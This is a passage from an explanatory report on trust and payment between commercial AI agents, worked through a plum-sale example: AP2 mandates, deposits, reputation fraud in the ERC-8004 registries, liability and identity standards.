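4. The agent signs a closed mandate of each kind. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its text, which ties them to this order.
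5. The buyer's payment provider checks that 400 is within the limit and issues a payment token for the order.
6. The grower checks that the checkout is the one it signed, and that the goods and the seller are among those Alex approved.
7. The grower's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The grower and the processor each return a signed receipt.

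Ordinary code must run all of these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. The grower could persuade the agent to accept a bad price with a well-written message, but the payment provider would still refuse to approve 600.

The design also protects some of the buyer's secrets. The agent reveals only the grower's own entry in the list of permitted sellers, so the grower does not learn who its rivals were. The grower also does not normally need the Payment Mandate, which contains the limit of 500 and would therefore reveal the ceiling of 10 a box. However, AP2 allows a seller to act as its own payment processor. A grower that did so could see the limit, but only after signing the price for this order, and could use it the next time the two agents bargain.

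If the sale ends in a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each side approved.

| Complaint | Do the records settle it? |
|---|---|
| The buyer denies ordering any plums | Yes, the buyer's signed mandate covers the order |
| The buyer says its agent spent more than Alex allowed | Yes, by comparing the payment with the limit |
| The grower says the agreed price was 9 | Yes, the grower signed a checkout at 8 |
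| The buyer says its agent should have paid only 7 | Yes, against the buyer, since 8 was within the limit |
| The boxes never arrived | No, the receipts cover the order and the payment |
| The plums were bruised | No, the records contain the description but not the fruit |

The fourth complaint could be common, because shopping agents readily accept the first offer they receive. A mandate protects Alex only from an agent that exceeds its limits, and paying 10 a box is within them.

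On the last complaint, a mandate can record a promise that helps the buyer. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the seller and the commerce system, and the checkout in its shoe example includes a 30-day return policy. If the grower signed a checkout that promised a refund for every bruised box, it could not later deny the promise, but somebody would still have to check the plums for bruises. AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others. It also does not yet specify how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another, so it does not solve Alex's problem with the haulier.

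### Six grounds for trusting an agent

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another. This report adds the examples from the plum sale.

| Ground for trust | In the plum sale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The grower's own Agent Card | Nobody has checked it |
| Brief (a credential, usually from a third party) | An inspector's certificate | It may be out of date, or the inspector careless |
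| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that the grower's grading program ran correctly | The program may have graded the wrong fruit |
| Stake | A deposit the grower loses if it lies | Someone has to establish who is at fault |
| Reputation | Reviews from earlier buyers | Reviews can be fake, and they come too late for the first victim |
| Constraint | The spending limit of 500 | It caps the loss but leaves the grower free to lie |

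Hu and Rong find that A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, and AP2 on credentials, proofs and constraints. ERC-8004, a set of public registries for agents, directly supports every ground for trust except constraint, but its users can ignore most of these grounds. Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground is enough, and recommend proofs and stakes for any action that could do serious harm.

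The comparison covers the schemes' designs but does not measure their performance. The preference for proof also suits some goods better than others. A buyer of calculations can demand proof that the selling agent did them correctly. A plum buyer has to rely more on inspections and penalties, because no cryptographic proof can show that a plum is sound.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a grower earns 100 more by passing off bruised plums as sound than by dealing honestly, and buyers catch such lies one time in five. The grower has put up a deposit, which it loses if a buyer catches it. With a deposit of *S*, the lie brings in 100 and costs *S*/5 on average, so it stops paying only when *S* is above 500. For a gain *G* and a chance of detection *p*, the rule is:

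> *S* > *G* / *p*

This assumes the grower keeps the 100 even when caught. If it must also give the money back, any deposit above 400 is enough.

| Chance of catching the lie | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | More than 100 |
| Four in five | More than 125 |
| One in five | More than 500 |
| One in twenty | More than 2,000 |

If the buyer catches only one lie in five, the grower must deposit more than the 400 it will receive for the plums. If the buyer inspects the boxes well enough to catch four in five, the deposit can fall to a little over 125. Hu and Rong recommend small refundable deposits for purchases of moderate value and larger ones where more harm is possible. The plum example suggests that the chance of detection matters just as much, because a small deposit does little to deter lying if the buyer rarely checks.

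Inspection mistakes make deposits expensive for honest sellers. Suppose inspectors also blame an honest grower one time in ten. Lying then raises the risk of losing the deposit only from 10% to 20%, so the deposit has to exceed 1,000 to deter it. An honest grower would lose more than 100 per order on average, more than its entire gain from selling at 8.

It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit. If the buyer gets the 500, it has a strong reason to bruise a few plums and complain. Sending the money to a neutral fund removes that temptation, but leaves a buyer who really was cheated without compensation. A compromise would be to cover the buyer's loss from the deposit and send the rest to the fund.

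A deposit must also cover every order that depends on it. If the same 500 backs ten orders at once, a grower that cheats all ten buyers gains 1,000 and can lose only 500, so the deposit would not deter it even if cheating were always detected. Hu and Rong add that deposits do not deter attackers who will accept a loss to cause damage, and that large deposits keep poorer sellers out of the market.

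Deposits work best when anyone can check the result. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentChain, a system for buying computation. The customer puts its payment in escrow, and the worker locks up a deposit. Anyone watching can dispute the worker's answer. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a calculation of four billion steps. A program runs that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. A dispute over a delivery of fruit can't be settled this way, because the delivery can't be rerun.

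### Reputation when a new name costs nothing

A bad reputation can work like a lost deposit, since a known liar loses future sales. Citing Friedman and Resnick (2001), Hu and Rong write that even an ideal reputation system needs plentiful honest feedback and identities that are not easy to fake.

Even if every cheated buyer posts an honest review and nobody deals with a grower that has a bad one, a grower that cheats can register under a new name and start again. Each lie earns it 100, so bad reviews deter cheating only if a new name costs more than 100. If buyers expose only one lie in five, a name has to cost more than 500, the same as the deposit.

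Buyers can impose that cost themselves by paying newcomers less. To wipe out a gain of 100 on 50 boxes, they would have to cut the price of a new grower's first order by more than 2 a box. That would lower the price from the normal 8 to below the grower's cost of 6, so every honest newcomer would have to sell their first order at a loss.

A grower can also build a good record on small orders and then cheat on a large one, which Hu and Rong call reputation milking. Reviews that count recent orders more heavily do not prevent this, because the grower's recent record is good until it cheats.

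ERC-8004 provides the clearest evidence of what happens when names and reviews both cost little to create. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* as an extension to A2A, with three registries on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. One lists agents, one stores feedback about them, and one records independent checks of their work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected everything in the first two registries on three blockchains, from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

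| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

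The reviewers' behaviour suggests coordination but does not prove fraud in each case. The prices in the last row are a clearer problem, because the plum grower could invent an excellent record, or ruin a competitor's, for less than the value of one plum. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. The scores are also hard to compare, because reviewers choose what to measure. One may report how often an agent was online and another how well it did its job.

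The designers had expected some of this. A later text of the proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that fake identities can inflate a reputation and expects others to build services that rate reviewers. A buyer could, for instance, count only reviews from shops it already knows. Requiring proof of payment with each review would help less than it seems to, because a grower could buy its own plums through a second account at a net cost of little more than the transaction fee.

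*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little real use. Reputation may still work in a market where names are expensive, such as one that admits only registered companies.

### Who answers for an agent's false statement

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities. A buyer who receives bruised plums therefore has to bring its claim against a person or a company, most obviously the grower whose agent said the plums were sound. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong fare information that its website chatbot had given a passenger, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This small-claims decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning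 would apply easily to the grower.

Responsibility is less clear when several parties contributed to the mistake. Chan and colleagues mention the employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them. AP2's documentation adds the agent's developer, the card issuer and the payment processor. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use when they write their own liability rules, but it does not specify which party is responsible.

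Liability deters a seller only if someone is likely to sue. A buyer that paid 400 for bruised plums and resold them to a jam factory for 200 has lost 200, which is less than most lawyers would charge to pursue the claim. A seller in another country has even less reason to fear a lawsuit. For small orders, a refund through the payment company is probably a more realistic threat than a lawsuit.

The buyer also has to find the grower. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company as a number plate links a car to its driver. The link does not have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim. Binding would also make new identities harder to get, which reputation systems need. But many existing services identify their users only by a pseudonym, and anyone wanting to hide can strip identifying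 data from a message.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents to their owners. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase or idea, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model can then search its records for the canary and identify the account. In tests on real agents, distinctive words were enough to find owners who were not hiding. To find owners who were hiding, the researchers used canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing. The method depends on the supplier's cooperation, so it would not help against a grower that runs a model on its own computers.

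### What is in use and what is still a proposal

| Scheme | Available now | Missing or still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A2A card signing | An exact method since version 1.0, with support in the Python and JavaScript toolkits | Any obligation to sign |
| AGNTCY identity | Signed badges and standing permissions for tools | Tokens tied to a single task |
| AP2 | Version 0.2, with sample programs | Mandates that one agent can pass to another, and a dispute procedure |
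| ERC-8004 | Registries for identity and feedback | A registry for independent checks, which had no confirmed launch by 13 May 2026 |
| Identity binding for agents | Logins that identify the user of a service | A common system for exchanges between agents |

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) still listed ERC-8004 as a draft in June, months after people had begun to use it. ERC-8004's penalties are further from being in place than its registries, because the proposal leaves penalties to whichever outside system checks the work. AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, where two working groups will continue to develop it.

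Much of the other work on identity is taking place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, which may change or lapse before they become standards. The draft closest to everyday use, on Client ID Metadata Documents, covers how agents log in at other companies. At present, someone usually has to register each agent with each partner in advance and exchange a secret. Under the draft, an agent instead identifies itself with a web address where its owner publishes its public keys. AGNTCY reports that MCP's July 2026 specification already recommends this method for parties that have not registered with each other.

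Two other drafts deal with chains of agents like the one from Alex to the grower. Transaction Tokens carry a record of earlier requests that later agents cannot alter, but only within one organisation's systems, so the record would not reach the haulier. The second draft covers sharing authorisation information between organisations.

*A2A Trust* (2026), an August draft, would give each agent a certificate that leads back to a trusted registry. In its example, the certificate names the agent's owner, lists what the agent may do, allows it to start up to five other agents and expires after an hour. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), from February, would let an agent reveal selected parts of a signed card. For example, a grower could prove that it held a food safety certificate and keep the rest of the card private.
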